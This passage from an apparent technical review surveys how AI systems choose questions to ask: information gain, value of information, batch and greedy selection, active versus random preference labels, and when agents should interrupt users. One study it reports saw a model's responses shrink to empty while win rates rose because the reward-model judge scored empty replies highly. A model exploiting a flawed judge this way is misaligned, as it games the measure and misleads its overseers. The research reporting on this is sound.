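In this example, the committee splits in proportion to the agent's probabilities. With four of the five rules, the agent finds out about the badges, deletes the folder without asking, and has a one in ten chance of losing 50.

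The two scores peak at different probabilities. If p is the probability that the deletion is acceptable, information gain is highest at p = 0.5. The value of information is the smaller of 10p and 50(1 − p), which is highest at p = 5/6, where deleting and refraining have equal expected utility. Even at p = 0.99, when the answer carries only 0.08 bits, the question about the folder is worth as much as the one about the badges. If an unwelcome deletion were worth 1 instead of −50, the answer would carry the same 0.47 bits but have no value, since the agent would delete the folder either way.

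The two rules sometimes agree. *UpliftMem* (2026), a paper on memory retrieval for AI agents, shows that in its statistical model they rank questions in the same order when all the questions bear on one fixed choice between two options. Their rankings differ when questions bear on different choices, because the stakes of each choice and how far ahead the leading option currently is then matter too.

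*On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) traces the idea of valuing information by the decision it improves to Howard (1966), and *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* named this value as the ideal basis for choosing queries. Most systems use something else, for good reasons. Calculating the value requires finding the best plan under every answer to every question, and for a robot, finding each plan may require training a new policy. This would be easy for the perfect searcher in Christiano's model. Houlsby and colleagues add that the decisions the answers will serve may be unknown in advance, or that one estimate may need to work for many decisions.

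Value of information also depends on the system's estimate of the stakes. If the agent estimated the loss from an unacceptable deletion at 5 when it was really 50, it would value question B at 0.5, no more than the question about badges. This error would not affect information gain, but that measure would still rank the badges question first.

### Asking only what separates the best plans

Several methods compromise by measuring information in bits, but only information about things that affect the decision. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can take four steps in a small grid with walls, which contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. It doesn't know how much the person likes any of them, but more food is always better. Only two routes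 could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot asks only about the apple and the corn. If it were trying to learn the whole reward function, it would ask about all four items.

The method starts by drawing a reward function at random from the system's current belief and finding the best policy for it. Repeating this produces a set of policies that could each turn out to be best. Writing G(π) for the total reward of policy π, the system then picks the two policies whose difference in reward is most uncertain, and asks the question that is most informative about that difference:

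$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\big(G(\pi) - G(\pi')\big), \qquad q^* = \arg\max_q I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\, a\big)$$

H is again entropy, and I is the information the answer a provides about the difference. Lindner and colleagues considered asking directly which policy is best, but that would use questions to distinguish policies that are almost equally good.

Tests of the method used simulated answers. In the clearest case, a simulated expert rated clips of a swimming robot that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 queries, the policy learned with the new method scored 2.4 points below a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 13.3 points below for ordinary information gain. For a four-legged robot, the gaps were 2.2 and 17.2 points. Ordinary information gain spread its questions along the whole corridor, whereas the new method began with clips near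 the start and moved further along as the robot learned to advance. The new method's estimate of the reward function was not necessarily more accurate overall, which supports the argument that improving accuracy in irrelevant places wastes queries.

The advantage was smaller in other experiments. In a simple driving task, the method did only slightly better than information gain. With neural networks in place of simpler statistical models, and 1,400 comparisons in each of eight standard movement tasks, it did better on average but worse than random questions in a few tasks. It is also slow, because it has to keep finding new candidate policies. The corridor experiments took about 40 hours each, compared with two or three for the other rules. Finding the candidates only once, at the start, cut that to 10–20 hours but raised the shortfalls to 7.6 and 12. Forty hours of computing is reasonable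 if each query takes an expert an afternoon, but probably not if it takes ten seconds.

Bajgar and colleagues apply a similar idea to demonstrations. Their rule selects demonstrations for the information they give about regret, which is how much worse the current policy does in each situation than the best policy. Once the system has established that one action beats another, it doesn't need to learn by how much. They prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations this rule needs to produce a policy that is close to the best with high probability, even when the demonstrator makes mistakes.

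However, a reward function learned for one task may be wrong for the next. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method might not be the best choice for learning a reward that generalises. In the food example, a robot that can take six steps might reach the pear, which it never asked about.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide which differences matter. The designer supplies a function f(u, u′) that is high when two candidates lead to similar behaviour where the system will be used. The system then asks the question after which the remaining candidates should be most alike:

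$$q^* = \arg\max_q \sum_a \frac{E_{u,u'}\big[P(a\mid u)\,P(a\mid u')\,f(u,u')\big]}{\bar P(a)}$$

The product P(a | u) P(a | u′) is large when the answer a is likely under both u and u′, so the formula averages f mainly over pairs of candidates that remain plausible after the answer. When all the remaining candidates lead to the same behavior, the system has no reason to ask more questions, even if it can't tell which candidate is correct. Ordinary information gain corresponds to an f that rewards only certainty about u itself.

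Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. The first checks whether two candidates predict the same answers to a set of comparisons, and the second whether they rank behaviours alike. The third is an established measure of distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. In every experiment, the system learned from simulated operators in one setting and applied what it learned in another. In one, it asked questions about one model of robot arm to learn where a different model should hold a spoon for a patient. In another, it learned what counts as good writing from comments on a veterinary forum and applied this to a philosophy forum. The new rules outperformed information gain in every experiment, by up to 85%.

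That result is consistent with *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), which argues more generally that a learner can become more certain about its parameters without improving the predictions that matter, unless its rule for choosing questions accounts for the cases it will have to predict. The designer has to list those cases, and a question that looks irrelevant to every case on the list may be crucial for one the designer left out, such as the thoroughness settings at which the robot scrubs the varnish off the desks.

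### Knowing when to stop

If questions have a cost, the system also has to decide whether the best one is worth asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost c(q) from the information gain of each question, and the robot stops when the difference is negative for every remaining question. The cost can vary with the question, for example with the time it takes to answer. In their simulations, the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

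Information gain is measured in bits, but answering a question takes the operator's time, so the two can't be compared directly. If the conference agent requires at least 0.6 bits from each question, it asks about the badges, which would provide 1 bit, and skips the folder, which would provide 0.47. Value of information puts both the benefit of an answer and the burden of asking in units of utility. If an interruption lowers the operator's utility by 1, the agent asks about the folder and picks the badges at random. *Beyond Labels* (2026) avoids converting between bits and time by choosing the question with the most bits per unit of time. This is useful for deciding between, say, asking for a favourite and asking for a full ranking, which provides more information but takes longer, but it doesn't tell the system when to stop asking.

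Bıyık and colleagues also prove that their stopping rule is optimal. Their proof relies on the fact that the questions on a fixed list can only become less informative, on average, as the system works through them. But a system can instead choose each question based on earlier answers. Suppose the operator cares about either the food or the hotel rooms, with even odds, and has one favourite among four menus or among four types of room. They answer at random when asked to choose within the subject they don't care about. "Food or rooms?" yields 1 bit. "Which menu?" and "Which room?" also yield 1 bit each, since half the time the answer is random. If the system deducts 1.2 bits for each question, it stops at once under the rule. Yet if it first asks "food or rooms?" and then follows up on the right subject, the second answer yields 2 bits, so the two answers together yield 3 bits against a deduction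 of 2.4.

### One question at a time

The menu example shows why choosing the best single question usually only approximates the best plan. Nearly all of the rules above are greedy, meaning that the system picks the question that scores highest now, gets the answer, and repeats. To find the best plan for a whole series of questions, it would have to consider every possible answer to the first question, every second question it might ask after each answer, and so on. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) note in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* that finding the plan with the fewest questions is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general, and that even approximating it closely is hard.

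Greedy choice works well when questions have diminishing returns. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) shows that if a question's expected benefit can never increase as more answers come in, a greedy system achieves at least 63% of the benefit of the best possible plan with the same number of questions. The question about menus violates this condition, since its benefit doubles once the system knows that the operator cares about food.

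Golovin and colleagues show that greedy rules for choosing questions can perform very poorly. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses are equally likely, 999 of them recommend the same plan, and each question asks whether one particular hypothesis is true. The system can learn which plan to choose by asking only about the one hypothesis that recommends a different plan. But a greedy rule that picks the question expected to rule out the most hypotheses scores all the questions equally, so it may need about 500 questions on average before it can stop. Measuring information about the plan instead of the hypothesis fixes this case, but Golovin and colleagues construct others in which that rule also does very poorly. They report poor performance for greedy value of information as well.

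One method draws a line between every two hypotheses that recommend different plans, weighted by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts a line if it rules out the hypothesis at either end, and the system asks the question with the highest score, which is the weight it is expected to cut. This score has diminishing returns. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and answers without errors, the expected number of questions is at most about 15 times the minimum. The method handles errors by treating each possible pattern of mistakes as a separate hypothesis. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (2014) proves that a related score, which groups hypotheses by the decision they support, also has diminishing returns.

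How much a system loses in practice by choosing questions greedily seems to depend on the task. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compared five greedy rules for learning a new user's preferences and found that their scores differed by at most 0.04. It argues that planning ahead would add little there, because each answer also updates the predictions for everything the system hasn't asked about. This evidence is indirect, since none of the five rules planned ahead, and the paper predicts that planning will matter more when the system can ask only a few questions.

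*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) made a more direct comparison in Twenty Questions, with the language model GPT-5 continuing each game after the opening question. Choosing the opening question for its immediate information left the fewest possibilities after one answer. But planning for two questions left 25.8 possibilities after two answers instead of 28.0, and planning for three left 18.0 after three answers instead of 20.3. In a simulated human–robot system, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) needed 413 queries when its rule combined information gain with lookahead, and 563 to reach the same accuracy with information gain alone. *Preference Construction* (2025) goes further and plans whole series of questions with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising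 ones.

Planning is another problem for value of information. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) uses it to decide when a robot should question an expert, and calculates it as if each question were the last for the current task. This can overvalue a question that the robot could just as well ask later, or undervalue one that is only useful together with a follow-up. In the menu example, "food or rooms?" has no value on its own, because knowing the subject doesn't help the agent pick a menu or a room.

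### Ten questions at once

Choosing one question at a time also makes the operator wait while the system works out the next. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports computation times of 36 to 146 seconds per question in four simulated tasks. At 146 seconds each, 60 questions would involve almost two and a half hours of waiting. When the system chose ten questions together, it needed about three seconds per question, or three minutes for all 60. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of batches, because the slower method designed each question from scratch while the batch methods chose from a prepared pool. Batches also help when the system has to retrain a large model after each round of answers.

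The simplest way to fill a batch is to take the ten questions with the highest individual scores. *BatchBALD* (2019) describes this as the usual practice with information gain. These ten would be the best choice if the information in their answers added up, but the highest-scoring questions are often near-copies of each other, so their answers overlap. On the thoroughness dial, all ten would be about settings close to 0.5. Scoring every possible batch as a whole would avoid this but is impractical, since there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 questions out of 200.

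Biyik and colleagues therefore score a batch for both informativeness and variety, using a determinant. For two questions with information gains g₁ and g₂ and similarity s, the simplest version of the score is proportional to

$$g_1^2\, g_2^2\,(1 - s^2)$$

Two questions with a similarity of 0.95 score a tenth as much as two equally informative ones with a similarity of 0.1. The system builds the batch by repeatedly adding the question that raises the score most. In tests with simulated operators, the system learned fastest with this method in four of five tasks, and simply taking the top ten questions was the worst method overall.

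Even a perfectly varied batch requires more questions than asking one at a time, because the system can't use the first answer to choose the second question. Ten simultaneous questions about the dial can at best divide the range into eleven equal parts, each about 0.09 wide. Two batches of five can narrow the range to about 0.03, and ten questions in sequence can narrow it to less than 0.001. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and increasing their size, since the first few answers change the system's beliefs most.

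## Do chosen questions beat random ones?

Choosing questions takes computing time, and it works only if the system's estimates of its own uncertainty are fairly accurate. Random selection needs neither, and it also produces some variety among the questions. An acquisition rule, which selects the questions to ask, therefore has to beat random selection with the same number of labels. Many rules have failed to do so in reward modelling and language model training.

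In 2017, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compared its committee rule with random selection and found that the rule helped on some tasks, made no difference on some and did harm on others. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019), an Oxford master's thesis, tested seven possible explanations for these mixed results. In 2022, *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* found that pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels when they chose the examples themselves. Later studies have reported anything from a saving of two thirds to a loss, partly because they differ in what random questions would have contained anyway.

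### When the useful cases are rare

Clarke's first task was to balance a pole on a cart. The system chose pairs of short clips, and a program used the true score to pick the better clip in each pair. Four acquisition rules, including information gain, did about as well as random selection over 20 runs each. About 30 labels were enough to solve the task, and Clarke suspects that the system's uncertainty estimates were still too poor at that point to guide its choices. In an earlier study of image classification, information gain showed no advantage before about the fiftieth label.

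The second task was a four-by-four grid in which an agent had to reach a goal square. When the agent moved at random, it reached the goal in 17% of the clips, and in a single run random questions again did about as well as chosen ones. Clarke then put a lava square close to the goal, after which about 95% of clips had a total reward of zero, 4% had a negative one and only 1% had a positive one. Most randomly selected questions were about pairs in which nothing happened. The agent solved the task with fewer labels when questions were chosen by information gain, although this result comes from only three runs.

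How much a rule can gain this way also depends on how many candidates it is applied to. Clarke's system, like the 2017 one, drew ten times as many random pairs of clips as it had questions and applied the rule only to those. Suppose there are ten questions and one clip in 100 is informative. The 100 candidate pairs will contain about two informative clips, and a good rule will find them, whereas ten random questions would have only about an 18% chance of including any. If one clip in 10,000 is informative, there is only a 2% chance that the candidates include one, so even a good rule will rarely help. Clarke gives the example of the Atari racing game Enduro, where an agent that explores at random hardly ever passes another car.

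### Near-copies

The 2017 system asked up to 500 questions at a time, and Clarke found that large batches were part of the problem. On both the cart and the lava grid, information gain did better when the system picked one question at a time and retrained before picking the next. In another test, Clarke filled half the pool with copies of a single pair. Random selection kept picking the copies and did much worse, while information gain with one question picked at a time was hardly affected.

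Retraining a large language model after every label is impractical, so questions are chosen in batches and near-copies become a problem again. Melo, Tigas and colleagues studied this problem with real human judgements in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024). Their pool held 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and the system had to learn to predict which summary people preferred. Plain information gain did no better than random selection, in line with a null result Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported in 2022. Only about 70% of the posts in each batch were distinct, because several comparisons of the same post scored highly together.

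Melo and colleagues added a second term to the score, which rewards posts whose internal representations in the language model are far from those of posts already chosen. With it, the system needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well. When they tested the same reward models on summaries of news articles, a kind of text absent from the training pool, the reduction was 68%. The 33% reduction barely changed when they replaced the underlying 7-billion-parameter language model with one of 70 or 140 billion parameters. Plain information gain still had no advantage on Reddit posts at those sizes, so a larger model does not fix redundancy by itself.

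Two features of the test probably make the savings look larger than they would be elsewhere. The pool contained only about 14,000 distinct posts, so random selection repeatedly picked posts it had already covered. The learning curve was also very flat, so it took thousands of additional labels to improve prediction slightly. On Reddit posts, the prediction error (average log loss) ran from roughly 0.63 to 0.61 for all the methods, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

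### Fresh candidates at every step

Clarke trained a reward model, and so did Melo and colleagues. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips this step and trains the language model directly on comparisons, making the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. In the online version, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge compares some of them, and the model is updated before writing new ones, so there is no fixed pool. The responses are "on-policy", meaning they come from the current version of the model.

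Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared chosen with random pairs in this setting. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. Other AI models, ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5, supplied the labels. Both methods had the same number of labels and 625 training steps, and each result is an average over three runs. The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the model's response after this training to its response before.

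The results cover 27 combinations of task, model and judge. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and the active rule in 10. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but random selection was ahead in all six cases with judges from the GPT-5 family. In the clearest case, random selection reached a win rate of 85% on harmlessness and the active rule 66%. When the largest model learned to follow instructions from GPT-5's labels, random pairs gave 55% and chosen pairs 49%, so training on the chosen pairs produced no improvement. Each round of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds without it.

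Oh and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that pretraining already gives a model most of what it needs, so almost any sample of comparisons can provide the little steering it still requires. The second is that the candidates come from the current model, so even random pairs reflect its present behaviour.

A third explanation is the rule itself. It picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most uncertain, then selects the pairs with the largest gap between the scores that the model implicitly gives the two responses. A large gap means that the model assigns a high probability to one ranking. In DPO, the less probable a label is under the model, the larger the update. If the gap is 3 and the label confirms the model's ranking, the update is only about a tenth as strong as for a tie. A rule that favours large gaps will therefore often select comparisons that change the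 model little. This would also explain why, with GPT-5-mini as the judge of harmlessness, the active rule gave lower win rates for all three models but slightly better scores on general ability. Oh and colleagues tested no other active rule, such as one that rewards variety, so their result is weaker evidence about active selection in general than their title suggests.

The active rule did seem to prevent some breakdowns. On harmlessness, with two of the weaker judges, random selection lowered one small model's scores on seven standard tests of general ability by an average of 9.6 and 12.4 percentage points, while the active rule left them almost unchanged. The large variation between runs suggests that about one run in three failed badly. But on instruction-following, another model lost 9.4 points with the active rule and gained 1.1 with random selection, so the apparent protection may be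 due to chance.

These breakdowns also show that win rates can mislead. In one case, the small model's responses grew shorter until, by step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty. Meanwhile, the win rate rose above 70% because the judge was a reward model that gave high scores to empty responses.

### How much of the gain comes from choosing?

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) also trained language models with DPO, on mathematics and physics problems, but found that active rules usually beat random selection. Xu and colleagues credit their standard active rule to the same 2024 paper by Muldrew and colleagues that Oh and colleagues cite for theirs, but the two rules choose opposite kinds of pairs. The version tested in *COACT* selects the pairs whose ranking the model predicts with the least confidence.

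The paper's own method, CoAct, supplements human labels with labels taken from the model's answers. The model answers each problem eight times, and if enough of the answers agree, CoAct treats the most common one as correct. It asks the human to label the problems on which the answers disagree most, as well as problems on which the model is consistent but which look unlike those it has previously got right, since it may be consistently wrong there. The model also writes new practice problems, using ones it has solved as examples. GPT-5, given the reference answers, stood in for the human and labelled 300 pairs in each of four rounds.

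The table shows the percentage of test problems that Llama3-8B, the weaker of two models, solved at the end. GSM8K covers school mathematics, MATH covers competition problems, and WebInstruct covers physics.

| Selection of the 1,200 paid labels | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.5 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Random | 34.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| Best older active rule | 39.4 | 13.1 | 14.9 |
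| CoAct's selection alone | 36.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| CoAct with its free labels and new problems | 43.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

On school mathematics, CoAct beats random selection by 9 points, but less than 2 of those points come from how it selects questions. Most of CoAct's advantage comes from the additional training data. An older selection rule, which combines uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the ranking, worked better than CoAct's rule on all three subjects. With random selection, the physics score fell to 4.7% after two rounds before recovering. Small differences in the table may be noise, because Xu and colleagues report no variation between runs.

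Results for the stronger model, Qwen3-4B, support part of the argument about pretraining. It already solved 88% of the school problems, and after four rounds all the methods were within 1.3 points of one another. In competition mathematics, random selection beat all three older active rules by less than a point. In physics, however, the model started at 36% and reached 44% with random selection and 52% with the best older rule. The benefit of choosing questions seems to depend on how much the model still has to learn about the task. That would also make the 2022 result less puzzling, since the pretrained models there were good at picking out examples with unusual features, such as rare product categories, that showed which of several possible tasks the user had in mind.

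Xu and colleagues also prove when free labels should help. If N paid labels are all correct and M free ones are wrong at random with probability e, below one half, the guaranteed shortfall from the best policy shrinks by a factor of at least

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{M(1-2e)^2}{N}}$$

With 300 paid labels and 3,000 free ones, the factor is about 2.1 if 20% of the free labels are wrong, but only 1.05 if 45% are. Both figures assume that errors are random. This assumption is important because a model that keeps making the same mistake produces labels that are all wrong in the same direction, which is how training on majority answers went wrong for Wang and colleagues.

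### Close calls

How well an active rule appears to perform can also depend on which preferences are counted. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that G- and D-optimality, the standard criteria for designing experiments, are poorly suited to preferences. Both criteria choose questions where the estimates are least precise, but predicting which of two responses a person prefers requires only the sign of the difference in utility.

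Suppose it estimates one difference at 2 ± 1.5 and another at 0.2 ± 0.6. The first estimate is less precise, yet the whole interval lies above zero, so the system already knows which response is better. The second interval runs from −0.4 to 0.8 and leaves the matter open. Zhao and Jun's rule asks about the pair with the highest value of

$$\text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated difference}|$$

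which is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second.

Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than a standard one. Suppose there are d unrelated preferences, all of strength 1 except for one of strength ε. The number of labels the standard rule needs to get every sign right grows as d/ε², because it spreads its questions almost evenly until the weakest preference is clear. For Zhao and Jun's rule, the number grows as d + 1/ε². With 100 preferences and ε = 0.1, the standard rule would need 10,000 labels and theirs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

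That entire fiftyfold saving comes from one preference that is nearly a tie. Its strength is 0.1, so the person picks the better option 52.5% of the time, and choosing the worse one for them lowers utility by 0.1 units. After about 100 labels, both rules have identified the other 99 preferences. A system optimized for the value of its decisions would probably stop there and gain nothing from the better rule.

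For the general case, Zhao and Jun design a second, more elaborate algorithm and bound the number of labels it needs. The leading term depends on the particular set of preferences:

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{V_\lambda(z)}{\Delta(z)^2}$$

Here λ is the share of questions that goes to each pair, Δ(z) is the true difference in utility for pair z, and V_λ(z) measures how imprecisely questions in those shares would estimate that difference. The hardest pair is the one with the highest ratio, and the best design makes that ratio as low as possible. Earlier bounds for this problem covered only the worst case, so they were the same for easy and hard sets of preferences. If no preference is stronger than 95 to 5, ρ* is at most about 2.6 times the corresponding term in a lower bound that applies to every method with the same guarantee.

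The full guarantee is far from practical. For 100 pairs described by 15 features, with no difference above 1 and a 5% risk of failure, the formula for the warm-up phase alone gives more than six million labels. The algorithm must also repeat all its main-phase questions at the end, because the proof requires data that the system did not choose in response to earlier answers. In a simulation of that size, Zhao and Jun used a simplified version with 75 warm-up labels. It settled more pairs than random selection and four other rules did. Uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection and every other rule. The pairs closest to a tie all involved the same combination of features, so it kept learning about that combination and neglected the rest.

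Zhao and Jun tried the simple rule on human judgements of chatbot responses. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a final layer that turns its representation of a response into a score, with 50 labels per batch. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data, scorers trained on the rule's choices predicted held-out preferences better than those trained on random selections or on the choices of the other four rules. D-optimal design did well early but then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. The rule was still ahead on average when the trained scorers picked the best of eight responses, but some of the differences were within the margin of error.

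Pairs of settings with similar utility also account for many of the queries in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, a simulation of assistive robots that adapt to their users. Each of 30 simulated users tried one setting after another and said whether the latest was better than the one before. The robot had to learn to predict these preferences with an error rate of at most 10%. One method, the boundary rule, uses lookahead to pick the setting expected to most reduce uncertainty about comparisons near the boundary between better and worse. Random selection required 958 queries, information gain 563, and the boundary rule 413. At two minutes per trial, that is about 32, 19 and 14 hours of a person's time. On pairs with a clear difference in utility, however, the boundary rule's error rate was below 10% after about 50 queries. On the easiest pairs, information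 gain did worse than random selection.

A method that needed fewer queries did not always produce a better robot either. After 1,000 queries, information gain and the boundary rule led to about equally good settings for users. The boundary rule did better only when the researchers restricted some of the robot's controls and the robot had to find the best remaining settings.

### Noise and missing features

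In the robot simulation, noisy answers increased the number of queries every method needed, but they also increased the relative advantage of the two active rules over random selection. Both rules subtract the user's own uncertainty, which works only if the system can distinguish it from its own. That gets harder as the number of relevant features grows. Information gain needed fewer queries than random selection when the user cared about few outcomes, but it needed more at the highest number tested, perhaps because it favoured combinations of outcomes about which the robot had almost no data. The boundary rule still needed fewer queries than random selection at that number.

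In theory, mild noise in a person's answers need not greatly increase the number of questions. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) describes a system that explores first and then asks a person whether particular actions were good or bad. The number of questions grows with the length of the task and the square of the complexity of the hypothesis class, but not with the required precision of the final policy. Kong and Yang compare this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses far more observations of the reward, and not with random questions. They also assume that the person's chance of answering correctly exceeds 50% by some fixed margin on every question, which rules out near-ties. Melo and colleagues cite agreement rates of only 60% to 75% between people who label the same comparisons.

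Kong and Yang's other main assumption is that the hypothesis class contains the truth. The robot simulation included cases where it does not. The simulated users' preferences were not simple weighted sums of outcomes, and a reward model that could represent only such sums never got down to 10% errors, even when the boundary rule chose the questions. Leaving out outcomes that the users cared about also increased the error sharply, whereas including irrelevant ones did only modest harm.

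## When should an AI agent interrupt its user to ask?

An agent already working on a task can act on its best guess instead of asking. It should ask only if the value of information from its best question outweighs the disruption to the user.

Suppose the agent organising the academic conference has to draw up a timetable. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the operator wants all the talks in one room and a 40% chance that they want parallel sessions. The right timetable is worth 10 to the operator, the wrong one is worth nothing, and having to answer a question reduces that value by 1. Guessing one room is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average and asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent should ask.

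This assumes that the first timetable is final. If the operator looks at a draft and sends it back when it is wrong, the agent can also learn by acting. Let k be the cost of a correction to the operator, including the time they spend reading the wrong draft. Acting first is then worth 10 − 0.4k, and asking is better only if k is above 2.5. More generally, if a correction repairs the mistake completely, the agent should ask when

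$$P(\text{wrong guess}) \times k \;>\; \text{cost of a question}$$

A draft on the operator's screen is easy to correct, so the agent should produce one without asking. It should ask before emailing the timetable to 300 speakers, because a mistake there would be hard to correct. If nothing can repair the mistake, as with a deleted folder, the loss itself replaces k. Because the rule compares averages, the agent will still act without asking when the chance of irreparable harm is small enough.

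### Simulating the answers

In practice the agent has to estimate these numbers. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gets the probabilities from the language model that runs the agent. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. It then writes a few multiple-choice questions and predicts how a user with each intention would answer. For each possible answer, it re-estimates the probabilities as if the user had given it. The agent uses these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, then subtracts a fixed penalty for asking.

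Dong and colleagues tested this on two versions of Twenty Questions: identifying one of 100 animals, worth 1, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases, worth 10. They compared the method with asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The table shows results for GPT-4.1.

| Method | Animals identified | Questions | Correct diagnoses | Questions |
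|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1% | 0 | 6% | 0 |
| Ask when needed | 68% | 17.8 | 53% | 6.3 |
| Ask ten questions | 60% | 10 | 78% | 10 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 59% | 8.5 | 65% | 6.5 |
| Value of information, price 0.01 | 76% | 11.8 | 78% | 8.1 |
| Value of information, price 0.05 | 74% | 11.5 | 78% | 8.0 |

An agent that stops asking once it reaches a confidence threshold does not consider how harmful a mistake would be. In one diagnosis, such an agent stopped after nine questions, 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome, while an agent using value of information asked thirteen and correctly diagnosed constipation. In an animal game, the agent using value of information stopped sooner, correctly choosing an alpaca after eight questions at 55% confidence, while the threshold agent asked seventeen.

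In the other two tasks, the agent chose a flight for a user whose earlier choices it had seen, and shopped online from a request with missing details. In the flight task, asking 1.5 questions on average earned as much reward as always asking four. In the shopping task, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, never asking scored slightly better than using value of information to decide whether to ask.

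The method also did badly when the penalty for each question was large. With Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the two guessing games, its lead over the best alternative grew from 0.34 at a penalty of 0.01 to 1.36 at a penalty of 0.05. At 0.10 it fell behind by 0.90, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored about zero. An agent with accurate estimates would do at least as well on average by following this rule as by never asking, so the model must have overestimated the value of its questions. Its probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

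### Acting first and being corrected

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes the option of acting and waiting for a correction. Its method, REVOIR, generates several guesses about what the user means and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. For each guess, it simulates the user's answer to each candidate question, then drafts and scores the response that would follow. It also simulates the corrections the user might make if it acted at once, and drafts and scores the responses to those. It then picks the better of asking and acting.

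In the first test, a language model simulated a user who asked ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has a 1947 version and a 1994 remake. Another language model marked the agent's final answer from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, an agent that answered immediately scored 0.49. An agent that had seen the correct answer scored only 0.62, so asking clarifying questions could not improve the score much.

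When the first answer was final, REVOIR scored 0.55 and asked an average of 5.6 questions. A version that maximised information gain, with the same word allowance, scored 0.54 and asked 9.1. An ordinary agent without any such calculation also scored 0.54 but asked only 3.8. A majority vote among 20 such agents scored 0.56 but used over three times as much computation as REVOIR.

The difference was clearer when users could correct the answer. REVOIR then asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, while the version based on information gain still asked 8.5 questions and received 1.7 corrections. Giving an ordinary agent more time to reason did not have this effect. With GPT-5.4-mini, it led to very few questions and did not consistently improve the answers.

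Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better without asking questions, provided it had some time to reason. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. The marking did not penalise long answers, so covering every meaning was a good strategy. This works for trivia but not for tasks like scheduling a conference, where the agent has to settle on one timetable.

The second test was cooking in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, about six percentage points more than an agent that always asked. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, about the same as the agent that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

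All of these users were simulated, and a small check with nine people suggests that real users may correct less often. People agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 answers, but on only 8 of the 18 that the simulated user had rejected. In six cases, people accepted an answer that conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. An agent that relies on corrections instead of questions needs users to notice its mistakes. Dismissive replies to questions were less of a problem for REVOIR. In the setting without corrections, it still gave the best answers when a fifth of the replies were dismissals such as "Just go with your best guess".

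### Training a model to ask

REVOIR's simulations used 11,000 to 22,000 tokens (pieces of text) per conversation, compared with 2,600 for an ordinary agent. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, move this work into training. They train a small model that watches an agent use software tools and can put a question to the user after each step. Its reward for a question Q with answer A is

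$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\Big]$$

Here G is a written description of what the user really wants, L is its length in tokens, and x is the conversation so far. The reward is positive if the answer makes G easier to predict. Staying silent earns zero, and a pointless question often earns a negative reward because it adds distracting text. During training, the simulated user reveals details only in reply to specific questions. Otherwise the model could earn rewards by asking whether there was anything else it should know. Like information gain in general, the reward does not depend on how much is at stake.

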